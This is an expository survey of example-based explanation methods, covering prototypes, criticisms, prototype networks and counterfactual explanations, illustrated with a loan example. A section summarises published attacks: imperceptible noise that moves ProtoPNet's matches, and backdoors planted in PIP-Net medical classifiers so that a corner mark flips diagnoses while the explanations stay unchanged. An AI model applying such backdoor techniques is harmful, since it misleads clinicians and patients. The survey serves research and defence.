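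Greedy search can still do well. In the example, it found a pair that no other pair beats. *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) also proves a different kind of guarantee for greedy methods. Its error bounds depend on the kernel's values having an upper limit, which is 1 for the kernel used here.

### Prototypes with weights

With 2 and 9 as prototypes, each counts for half, although three of the four applicants are near 2. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, correct this by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. Their method maximises

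Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σⱼ Σₗ wⱼwₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

where μⱼ is the average similarity of prototype j to the data. Since 2 and 9 have practically no similarity to each other, the best weight for each is simply its μ, which is 0.55 for 2 and 0.25 for 9. The weights reduce MMD² from 0.115 to 0.050 without changing either prototype. They also tell the auditor that the first refusal stands for more people than the second.

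ProtoDash chooses its next prototype by computing

μⱼ − Σₗ wₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

for every case not yet chosen and taking the largest. This is the witness function with weights in it. Once 2 is in the set, with a weight of 0.55, the value is 0.25 at 9 and 0.10 at 1 and 3, so 9 comes next. The case that the current prototypes most under-represent, which MMD-critic might show as a criticism, is the one that ProtoDash promotes. Gurumoorthy and colleagues accordingly describe criticisms as the examples that are farthest from the prototypes or have the least weight. On that view the difference between the two kinds of case is one of degree.

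The method works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, which removes the limit on similarities, but its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee depends on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the similarity table. Two nearly identical applicants push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero, which leaves almost no guarantee.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another, so the lender could search ten years of applications for the few that best represent this month's. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. As they increased the share of one digit in the dataset to be represented, ProtoDash picked more examples of that digit and gave them more weight.

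### Criticisms, outliers and mistakes

A criticism can be an outlier, a labelling mistake or an error by the model. It needn't be any of these, though people easily assume it is.

An outlier is far from the other data whichever prototypes are chosen. The applicant who owes 9 is always an outlier, but is a criticism only when no prototype is nearby. The witness function also gives a lone case very little weight in a large file. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applications, and 50 come from people who have similarities of 0.9 to one another but resemble neither the prototypes nor anyone else. The witness function is about 0.045 at each of these 50 people, and 0.001 at a person who resembles nobody else.

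Lloyd and Ghahramani found the same effect in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*. They fitted a bell curve to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, ignoring the two outliers. A test based on MMD then found no significant difference between the curve and the data, although the curve fit the outliers very poorly. They don't regard this as a failure, because a test that looks for too many kinds of discrepancy becomes bad at detecting any of them.

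The diversity term can cause outliers to be selected after all. In the file of 1,000, the first criticism would come from the group of fifty rather than from the loner. A second one from the group would add 0.045 to the sum, but the logarithm would subtract 1.66, since log(1 − 0.9²) = −1.66. The loner would add only 0.001 but incur no penalty, so it would be chosen ahead of every remaining member of the group. This may be why a reviewer wrote, in the reviews NIPS published of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), that the criticism step seemed to be an outlier-selection algorithm. The reviewer objected that Kim and colleagues hadn't compared it with any existing one. Their slides list that comparison, too, as future work.

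A wrong label has no effect on the basic version of MMD-critic, because the kernel doesn't use labels. Kim and colleagues also tried a kernel that sets the similarity of two cases with different labels to zero. If a clerk had recorded the second applicant who owes 2 as "approved", that person's similarity to the other four would be zero under this kernel. The witness function for that applicant would rise from −0.36 to 0.20, the same as for the applicant who owes 9. An auditor would still have to check the records to find out which of the two was a clerical mistake.

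A criticism need not be a case that the model gets wrong. When 2 is the prototype, the applicant who owes 9 is a criticism, although the loan model's score of 12 makes this the clearest refusal of the four. The applicant who owes 1 missed approval by only 2 points and is not a criticism. Descriptions of the method often blur this distinction. *SAMOSA* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which data people should label, describes criticisms as samples that do not fit the model well. That was literally true in Lloyd and Ghahramani's work, which compared real data with data generated by a model. When they applied the witness function to a neural network that generates handwritten digits, it revealed consistent mistakes, such as a 0 where the network should have produced a 7. MMD-critic replaces the generated data with prototypes, so the witness function shows where the prototypes represent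 the data poorly.

*MARGIN* (2017), which describes a method for finding prototypes and criticisms jointly, says that criticisms often include boundary cases, outliers and under-sampled regions. An auditor would respond differently to each, but the criticisms aren't labelled by type. For example, the auditor would examine the decision more closely for a boundary case and collect more data for an under-sampled region.

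### Describing the data or the model

None of the three definitions uses the model, so k-medoids and MMD-critic describe only the data, as raw distance does. Bien and Tibshirani's method would depend on the model only if the class labels came from the model's decisions.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows MMD-critic's output for the CIFAR photographs. The criticisms include many planes on white backgrounds, and the survey reasonably infers that most planes in the dataset are in the sky. A caption adds that the sky background is therefore "important for the plane". If this means important to a classifier, it doesn't follow, because the same pictures would still be criticisms even if the classifier ignored the background completely.

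One remedy is to measure similarity on the model's embeddings, as with neighbours, but this can turn prototypes into criticisms and criticisms into prototypes. In the lender's earlier files, C was a good prototype of the refusals and D was a criticism. If we compare the cases by score alone, D matches A and the original query, which also score 20, and C is unusual because it scores 11.

DEEL-AI's software documentation, *mmd critic*, shows how to run the method on a chosen layer of a network. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) takes the kernel itself from the trained model. Under this kernel, two cases are similar if small changes to the model's fitted parameters would have similar effects on how well the model fits each one, which is close to comparing gradients.

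A random forest provides its own measure of similarity between cases. The forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which uses a series of tests on the features to sort every case into one of its endpoints, called leaves. In the original measure, the proximity of two cases is the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. If two applicants share a leaf in 60 trees out of 100, their proximity is 0.6 and their distance is 0.4. A feature that no tree tests can't affect the result, and neither can the units in which the features are measured.

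*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses a refined version called GAP proximity. Each tree learns from a random draw of the training cases, which leaves some cases out and includes others more than once. To find the proximity of case i to case j, the method takes only the trees that left i out, finds the share of the draws in i's leaf that are copies of j, and averages these shares over the trees. If i's leaf holds five draws and two of them are j, that tree contributes 2/5. These proximities can recover the forest's own predictions, so they reflect how the model uses its training cases.

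Yampolsky and colleagues use these distances in k-medoids or in a second method. The second method repeatedly picks the case with the highest total proximity to its nearest neighbours of the same class, then removes that case and those neighbours. To choose criticisms, they replace the kernel in the witness function with proximity. They rank cases by the function's signed value, so a case nearly identical to the prototype can't come first.

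The prototypes, which are medoids, were tested by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype. The table shows the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The comparison has no published score for the forest on the fund data.

| Data | Forest itself | Prototypes by straight-line distance | Prototypes by GAP proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
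| Diabetes | 0.760 | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.978 | 0.912 | 0.930 |
| German credit | 0.668 | 0.549 | 0.677 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| Investment funds | | 0.330 | 0.555 |

The forest's proximities help a lot on three of the five datasets and a little on the other two. Most of the gain comes from using either forest proximity instead of straight-line distance, which averaged 0.683, compared with 0.778 for the original shared-leaf proximity and 0.780 for GAP. On the German credit data, the prototypes scored higher than the forest, which is possible only because the score measures agreement with the correct classes. A test of how well the prototypes explain the forest would measure agreement with the forest's predictions, including the wrong ones.

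The criticisms were more isolated than the prototypes, as expected. Their average outlier score, based on the forest's proximities, was 94 against 19 for the prototypes on the diabetes data, and 316 against 64 on the German credit data. The gap was small on the digits data, 5.4 against 4.8. In one illustration with the digits, two prototypes, a 4 and a 9, were enough for an F1 score of 0.997, and Yampolsky and colleagues suggest that criticisms may be unnecessary in such a case. They didn't test the prototypes or criticisms on people.

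### The pilot study of 2016

The main evidence that criticisms help people comes from a pilot study in Kim and colleagues' original paper (Jitkrittum reproduces the relevant pages). Four men took part, though Kim and colleagues give the number as three in their slides. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture from one of the groups. Participants had to say which group the picture belonged to, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

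Every participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and worked under four conditions in a balanced order. In one condition they saw all the images, a hundred per species. In the other three they saw a smaller set made up of prototypes, a mixture of prototypes and criticisms, or a random selection. These smaller sets were the same size, so each criticism took the place of a prototype.

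| Images shown | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20%) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41%) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random images | 55% (38%) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33%) | 1.86 (0.67) |

The results suggest that a careful selection of images is more useful than a random one, and that a large set takes longer to use and is no more informative. But these differences, of 20 to 30 points, come from only four people.

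The case for criticisms is weaker. Adding them raised accuracy by 12.5 points, but the standard deviations were 20 and 41 points. If the 72 scored answers were divided evenly, each condition had 18, and the difference amounts to about two answers. Participants also spent almost a third longer on each question when they saw criticisms, so some of the gain may have come from looking more carefully. Kim and colleagues define an interpretable method as one whose results a user can predict both correctly and efficiently, and criticisms raised accuracy but slowed participants down.

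The study also had no condition with criticisms chosen in some other way, and one of the NIPS reviewers pointed out that participants might have done just as well with random ones. Participants had to learn groups of animals, not predict what a classifier would do, so the study is evidence about understanding data and doesn't show how much of a model a few prototypes can convey.

Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and said they intended to run a larger one, which doesn't seem to have appeared. Nine years later, *SAMOSA* still cited the pilot as evidence that criticisms are useful. It also suggested that atypical examples might help people label data more accurately, but left that for future work.

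## Models that decide by comparing inputs with prototypes

Some models use prototypes to make their predictions, whereas the prototypes in the last section were found by searching the data, and a classifier may not use any of them. The best-known of these models is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. For a photograph of a bird, the explanation might be that its head looks like one woodpecker's head and its wing looks like another's.

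### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary image network, which turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. Each patch has an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For a standard dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

The network measures the distance d from each prototype to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

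s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only the highest of the 49 similarities counts. In one illustration, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The score for a class k is a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

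score(k) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ sⱼ

The weight between prototype j and class k starts at 1 if the prototype belongs to that class and at −0.5 if it doesn't. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations such as "this is a warbler because it doesn't look like a gull". A last step turns the class scores into probabilities.

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its embedding and its prototypes together. The loss penalizes wrong answers, training images with no patch near a prototype of their own class, and patches that come close to a prototype of a different class. At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training images of its class, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. Chen and colleagues prove that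 if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change a prediction that was correct and confident enough. The third stage adjusts the weights.

Adding prototypes raised accuracy for two of the six networks tested and never lowered it by more than 3.5 percentage points.

### What the explanation leaves out

Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with methods that explain a network after it has been trained. ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification", so it seems they must match how the network classifies an input.

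This is correct for the arithmetic, because anyone who has the similarities and weights can compute the class score from them. But the network gets those similarities by comparing embeddings, while people judge similarity by looking at the pictures.

Suppose the lender rebuilds its loan model as a prototype network. The embedding is still the score, and projection attaches the "refused" prototype to case D, which has the same score as the query and therefore the highest possible similarity. "We refused you because your application looks like this one" would accurately describe the calculation, but an applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 would see no resemblance to someone who earns 90 and owes 35. The lender could instead show case A, which has the same score and nearly the same finances as the query, and the explanation would look sensible without any decision changing.

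For photographs, the program must also choose which region to show. To mark a match, it stretches the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. This top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, however widely the evidence was spread. In a deep network, the embedding of one patch can depend on most of the photograph, so a match that appears to be based on a bird's head may depend partly on the branch behind it. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) cite work by Sacha and colleagues that used adversarial examples to evaluate this spatial misalignment, and work by Xu-Darme and colleagues on how faithfully different methods draw the patch.

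### Moving the match

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that they could move a match almost anywhere. In one example, ProtoPNet correctly matched a prototype head with the head of the bird in the photograph. They then added noise too faint for a person to notice, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and adjusted it over 40 steps to raise the similarity at a chosen place and lower it at the original one. The network now matched the prototype head with the bird's stomach, at a higher similarity than before, and still named the species correctly.

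They tried this on 200 photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each photograph, they attacked the five most similar prototypes and counted a success if at least one match moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks on noisy images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

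One match in five is a generous standard for success. Carefully designed noise fools most image networks, and nobody adds it to a photograph by accident. The second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it used JPEG compression, which is common. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all the training photographs of those species. A dataset that combines images from two sources could have a similar difference in compression.

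The networks were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the original test photographs. They had evidently learned to use the compression to rule out half the species. But the explanations showed only a patch of a bird beside a similar patch of another bird.

This is the same kind of flaw as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, except that snow is visible in a picture. Hoffmann and colleagues largely fixed the problem by compressing training images at random, regardless of species, which brought accuracy to between 74% and 78% on both kinds of photograph. But this fix requires knowing about the compression, which can't be seen in the prototypes.

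*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents one response, a method that explains the prototypes as well. It is applied to a ProtoPNet after training, so it brings back the kind of post-hoc explanation that ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What people made of the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first studies of ProtoPNet with people. They also tested ProtoTree, a successor that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, which colour the parts of an image that count towards a class. Each of the 19 studies had 50 participants recruited online.

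In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They never saw the species' names. These are the results for birds.

| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
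|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, although that was the lowest rate among the four methods. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. Grad-CAM's lead there is less impressive than it looks, because its figure fell to 26.4% on photographs that the model misclassified. The prototype models had no equivalent test on misclassified photographs.

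Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim, Meister and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. They conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently. The evidence for ProtoPNet is thin, because the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what these correlations would give with only ten data points, which could easily miss a real relationship.

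*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and hides the similarity scores that the model uses. HIVE's study did simplify the task. Participants made only the last two of up to ten decisions in ProtoTree's tree, because people in a pilot study found the full process overwhelming. But if the study had shown ProtoPNet's weighted scores, participants could have chosen among the four species by picking the largest total, without looking at the birds.

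Even though the explanations made wrong answers convincing, people valued them. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

### Birds classified by car parts

Those studies tested early models, and some later ones were designed to fix some of the faults. PIP-Net trains its embedding so that patches that look different to people are less likely to match. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and is several percentage points more accurate than a single ProtoPNet. Baniecki and Biecek tested adversarial attacks on both PIP-Net and ProtoViT.

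Researchers trained ProtoViT to recognise birds, then replaced its prototypes with the closest patches from a collection of car photographs and trained the model a little further. They also tried this with photographs of 13 bird species that were not in its training data. The table shows accuracy on the original bird test, averaged over five runs.

| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
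|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

One of these models recognises a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembles a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. The explanation is accurate, since the model does compare the eye with a headlight. The model probably works because a photograph's similarities to 2,000 reference points locate it in the embedding, whatever pictures those points came from. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean. Most people would miss an unfamiliar bird among the prototypes, though anyone would notice a car, and a match between two birds can look convincing for reasons that the model doesn't use.

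PIP-Net has no projection stage, so this substitution doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek gave it a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when a particular mark appears in the image. They further trained models that classified skin lesions or bone X-rays, using copies of images with a small mark in one corner and the opposite label. In one version of the attack, they also trained the model to give marked and unmarked images similar embeddings, so the explanation would barely change. With the most vulnerable of three networks, the mark reversed 91.0% of the skin-lesion classifications, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. Another version, which let the explanation change to support the false answer, reversed 97.3%.

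The explanation can fail to reveal the mark because it starts from the embedding, which the mark has already changed. Checking all the prototypes in advance doesn't help, because none of the images that illustrate them contains the mark. The attacker needs to influence the training, and the attack sometimes failed for a particular mark or corner, in which case the explanation highlighted the mark. But a hospital that obtains its model from someone else couldn't rule out a backdoor by reading the explanations.

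PIP-Net is also supposed to decline to answer when an image resembles none of its prototypes. In Baniecki and Biecek's tests, the medical models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never declined to answer.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. These models first predict named features, such as the colour of a wing, and then classify from those features. They have no prototypes to swap, but they need labels for the features or a way to generate them. Baniecki and Biecek knew of no work that had tried to put a backdoor in such a model.

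### Removing bad prototypes

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of papers from 2019 to 2024, finds that these models are not yet seen as a valuable alternative to explaining ordinary networks after training. The main concern is the quality and number of the prototypes. The survey also cites the narrow range of tasks and the lack of standard evaluation. Baniecki and Biecek complain that the field has stagnated, with researchers still using the same bird and car photographs.

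*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to improve a model by deleting prototypes they object to. Deleting a prototype usually means retraining the network, which can take days and may not solve the problem. To avoid this, the method prepares many equally good models in advance.

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error stays below a chosen limit. Donnelly and colleagues keep the embedding and prototypes fixed and vary only the final weights w. Near the best weights w*, the error is approximately

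error(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H records how sharply the error rises in each direction. The acceptable weights therefore fill an ellipsoid. To delete prototype j, the program takes the slice of the ellipsoid where wⱼ = 0. If there is no such slice, the model can't do without that prototype and stay within the limit.

For example, suppose two similar prototypes both have a best weight of 1, and other weights increase the error by

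(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.1(w₁ − w₂)²

with a limit of 0.5. Setting w₁ to 0 and leaving w₂ alone adds 1.1, which is too much. Raising w₂ to 1.8 at the same time adds only 0.36, so the deletion is acceptable. Much the same happened in a real case that Donnelly and colleagues show, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

They tried six networks on each of three image collections. Preparing the Rashomon set took less than 20 minutes every time, and test accuracy held up as they removed up to 100 random prototypes. Just deleting the prototypes and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy, but the Rashomon set makes it quick to check whether a deletion would hurt performance too much and provides a guarantee about performance on the training data.

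Deleting a prototype helps when it is visibly wrong, such as one that shows the background. It wouldn't help if the model relied on compression or a hidden mark, because nobody would know which prototype to delete. Deletion also leaves the embedding unchanged, so the weight may move to another prototype that depends on the same unwanted clue.

### Prototypes for existing models

More recent methods add prototypes to a model that is already trained. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) does this without any of the original data, which may be confidential. It rotates the classifier's internal features so that each one responds, as far as possible, to a single visual concept, and it reverses the rotation in the final layer, which leaves every prediction unchanged. It then adjusts an image generator's prompts until the pictures strongly activate one feature at a time. To explain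 a decision, it shows generated pictures of the features that contributed most.

The classifier keeps its accuracy, but the pictures now depend on a second model, the image generator. The prompts start from the class names, and a penalty keeps them close to those names. The method could therefore miss a feature that responds to something the generator rarely produces, such as compression artifacts.

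Prototypes can also explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. A Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, keeps a trained agent's embedding and chooses actions by comparing the current situation with a prototype, a typical situation for each action. People originally picked these prototypes by hand. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) select them automatically. They train a small network to group situations by action while preserving the local shape of the data, then use the real situation nearest each group's learned centre as the prototype.

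In a car-racing game, their version earned an average reward of 220.9, compared with 220.7 for a version with hand-picked prototypes and 219.6 for the original agent. A version that learned its prototypes together with the task, as ProtoPNet does, earned an average of −10.2.

Vamshi and Yang also tested whether the prototypes helped people predict what the car would do. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. Ten came from the standard game, where the car drove safely, and ten had new kinds of road and red obstacles, where it failed. The groups gave similar ratings for the standard game. For the other ten situations, the people who had seen prototypes gave ratings closer to the truth, while those who hadn't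 tended to overestimate the car's safety.

This result is more encouraging than HIVE's, but every unfamiliar situation in the study was also dangerous. Someone who had seen pictures of ordinary roads could do well just by noticing that a red obstacle looked out of place, without learning how the agent chooses its actions. Testing people on unfamiliar roads that the car could handle would have shown whether they had learned how the agent behaves or were only noticing unusual scenes. The comparison group had also read that the car had practised on millions of simulations, which may have made them more confident in it.

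## Counterfactuals, or what would have changed the decision

Neighbours and prototypes mostly show which cases belong together. A refused applicant may be more interested in the case closest to their own that the model decides differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions this way. Their counterfactual explanation gives some of the values behind a result, alternatives to those values, and the result the model would have returned with the alternatives and everything else unchanged. For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 10, it might be: "We refused your loan because your income was 40. With an income of 50, you would have got it."

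Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, without needing to know how the model works inside.

### The closest approved application

Many altered applications would get the loan, including one with an income of a million, so the method looks for the closest. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered input x′ that minimises

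λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the query, f is the model's score, y′ is the target score and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the query. They repeat the search with larger and larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This is Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in each feature k, with each change first divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD of income is the median gap between the applicants' incomes and the median income. For past cases A to D, the median income is 43.5 and the gaps are 1.5, 1.5, 8.5 and 46.5, so the MAD is 5. The MAD of debt is 2.5. Case D's very high income and debt have little effect on either MAD.

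The applicant needs 10 more points. The table compares three ways to get them.

| Altered application | Features changed | Euclidean distance | Plain Manhattan | Manhattan with MADs from A to D | Manhattan with MADs from A to D and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Income 40, debt 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Income 42, debt 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |

The third application, which changes both features, is the closest by Euclidean distance. This measure squares the changes before adding them, so a small change in either feature adds almost nothing to the distance, and the shortest route is to change both in proportion to the model's coefficients. Those are 1 and −2, so income rises by 2 and debt falls by 4. With Manhattan distance, each extra unit of change in a feature adds the same amount as the last. The closest counterfactual is therefore usually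 sparse, changing only the feature that gains the most points per unit of distance.

But with the MADs from A to D, all three applications tie, as does every other mixture of the first two, such as an income of 45 and a debt of 7.5. Adding past applicant Q, who earned 50 and owed 10, lowers the MAD of debt to 1 and makes the application that changes only income clearly the closest. Adding one applicant therefore changes the explanation, even though the model and the query stay the same.

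The search can also stop short of the target. With the MADs from A to D, each extra point of score adds 0.2 to the distance, so a λ of 0.1 gives a score of 29 and a λ of 1 gives 29.9. The lender would refuse an applicant with either score. A program should aim slightly above 30, or run its answer through the model before showing it to anyone.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. These are the answers for one student.

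| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| The same, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Manhattan distance with MADs | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

In the unadjusted distance, a change of one grade point counts the same as a change of one exam point, though grades vary much less, so the resulting counterfactual requires an impossible grade average. In an earlier run, race was handled as an ordinary number, and the counterfactual changed this student's race from 1 to −0.3. Wachter and colleagues then restricted race to 0 or 1.

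### Qualities that conflict

Closeness is only one of the qualities that people want from a counterfactual. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, define four measures for a set of them:

- Validity is the number of different counterfactuals in the set that really change the decision, as a share of the number requested.
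- Proximity is the average distance from the query with its sign reversed, so that closer cases score higher.
- Sparsity is the share of features that stay the same.
- Diversity is the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals in the set.

Plausibility, the degree to which a case resembles real inputs, needs a further measure, usually of how many real cases are nearby.

Proximity and sparsity conflict in the loan example, where the closest application by Euclidean distance changes the most features. Sparsity can also conflict with plausibility. If adding a doctorate is enough to change a model's prediction for a 22-year-old to high income, the sparsest counterfactual changes only the degree. A counterfactual that also changes the age to 30 is more plausible but less sparse.

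Diversity trades off against proximity to the query. With the MADs from A to D, the counterfactuals with an income of 50 and with a debt of 5 are 4 apart, and each is 2 from the query. Replacing the second with one that has an income of 30 and no debt doubles the distance between the two to 8. But the new counterfactual is 6 from the query, and following it would require the applicant to earn less.

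The closest counterfactual also tends to be fragile because it lies on the decision boundary. An applicant who reduced the debt to 5.1 instead of 5 would score 29.8 and be refused again. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) add in *FACE* that classifiers are less reliable near the boundary and where data are sparse, so someone who follows such advice may get the loan and then default.

### "Even if" explanations

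The same search can produce a semi-factual, an altered query that the model still decides the same way. The program moves from the query towards a counterfactual and stops just before the decision changes. For the applicant, the semi-factual is "even with an income of 49, we would have refused you", and the counterfactual is "with an income of 50, we would have approved you". Together they show that the decision changes between an income of 49 and 50, as long as the debt stays at 10.

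*Designing for Complementarity* (2024), a proposal for explaining models to healthcare workers, instead uses a counterfactual method to change the patient's record as little as possible while keeping the decision the same. This produces an artificial similar case. A good semi-factual, unlike a good counterfactual, needs a large change. An applicant with an income of 41 would count as a similar case, but "even with an income of 41" is much less informative than "even with an income of 49".

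### Gradient descent and sets of counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues use gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. They use it to adjust the input instead of the model's weights, taking each small step in the direction that reduces the total fastest. This works only if the model's score changes smoothly. A decision tree's output jumps from one value to another, so researchers have had to adapt the method, as *FOCUS* (2019) does for collections of trees.

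Gradient descent can get stuck at an answer that is better than anything nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results could serve as a varied set of explanations.

Mothilal and colleagues tested that idea and found that random starts often led to the same place. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, most of the ten counterfactuals requested for each person were duplicates or didn't change the decision. Their own method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for all k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once. It minimises

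(average penalty for failing to change the decision) + λ₁ × (average distance from the query) − λ₂ × det K

where K is a table of similarities with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance s apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + s)². DiCE averages the distance over the features, which puts the income-50 and debt-5 counterfactuals 2 apart and gives a determinant of 0.89. If the second had an income of 49 and a debt of 9.5 instead, the two would be only 0.2 apart and the determinant would be 0.31. All three applications are equally far from the query, so DiCE prefers the more varied pair.

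DiCE's penalty for not changing the decision falls to zero once the model is confident enough in the new decision, because the applicant doesn't need to change any further. After generating a counterfactual, DiCE makes it sparser by resetting features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays changed.

Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE on 500 test cases from each of four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, even when the researchers requested ten per case. The counterfactuals were also up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler methods, though farther from the query. The gain in diversity isn't surprising, since DiCE optimizes for it directly.

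Mothilal and colleagues estimated how much someone could learn from the counterfactuals. They built a nearest-neighbour classifier from the query and at most ten counterfactuals, and it predicted the model's decisions on similar cases about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. The classifier represents a person who reasons perfectly from the examples, and the researchers say that tests on real people are still necessary.

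### Integer programming

An integer program states the search as a quantity to minimise and a list of conditions. For the lender, it could minimise the weighted distance, require a score of at least 30, keep every amount in whole thousands and allow only one feature to change. A solver then looks for the best solution and proves that no better one exists.

A solver can also prove that no solution exists. Suppose the applicant can't earn more than 45 or reduce the debt below 8. The highest possible score is 45 − 16 = 29, so no counterfactual meets those limits. Gradient descent would also fail to find one, but the applicant couldn't tell whether the search had been too short.

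Vidal and Ferry call such guarantees the main advantage of these methods and the difficulty of scaling to large problems the main drawback. The guarantees also cover only the stated objective. On linear models, DiCE found more valid and more diverse counterfactuals than an integer program that Russell had designed for diversity. On COMPAS, Russell's program found at most four counterfactuals per person.

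### Paths through real cases

Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should lie in a region with plenty of real cases and that the way there should pass through such regions too. Their method, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), treats past cases as points on a map and joins those that are close together. The cost of moving between two joined cases is

−log(density halfway between them) × (distance between them)

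so steps through crowded regions are cheap. FACE then finds the cheapest route from the query to any case that has the wanted decision, enough confidence from the model and enough other cases around it.

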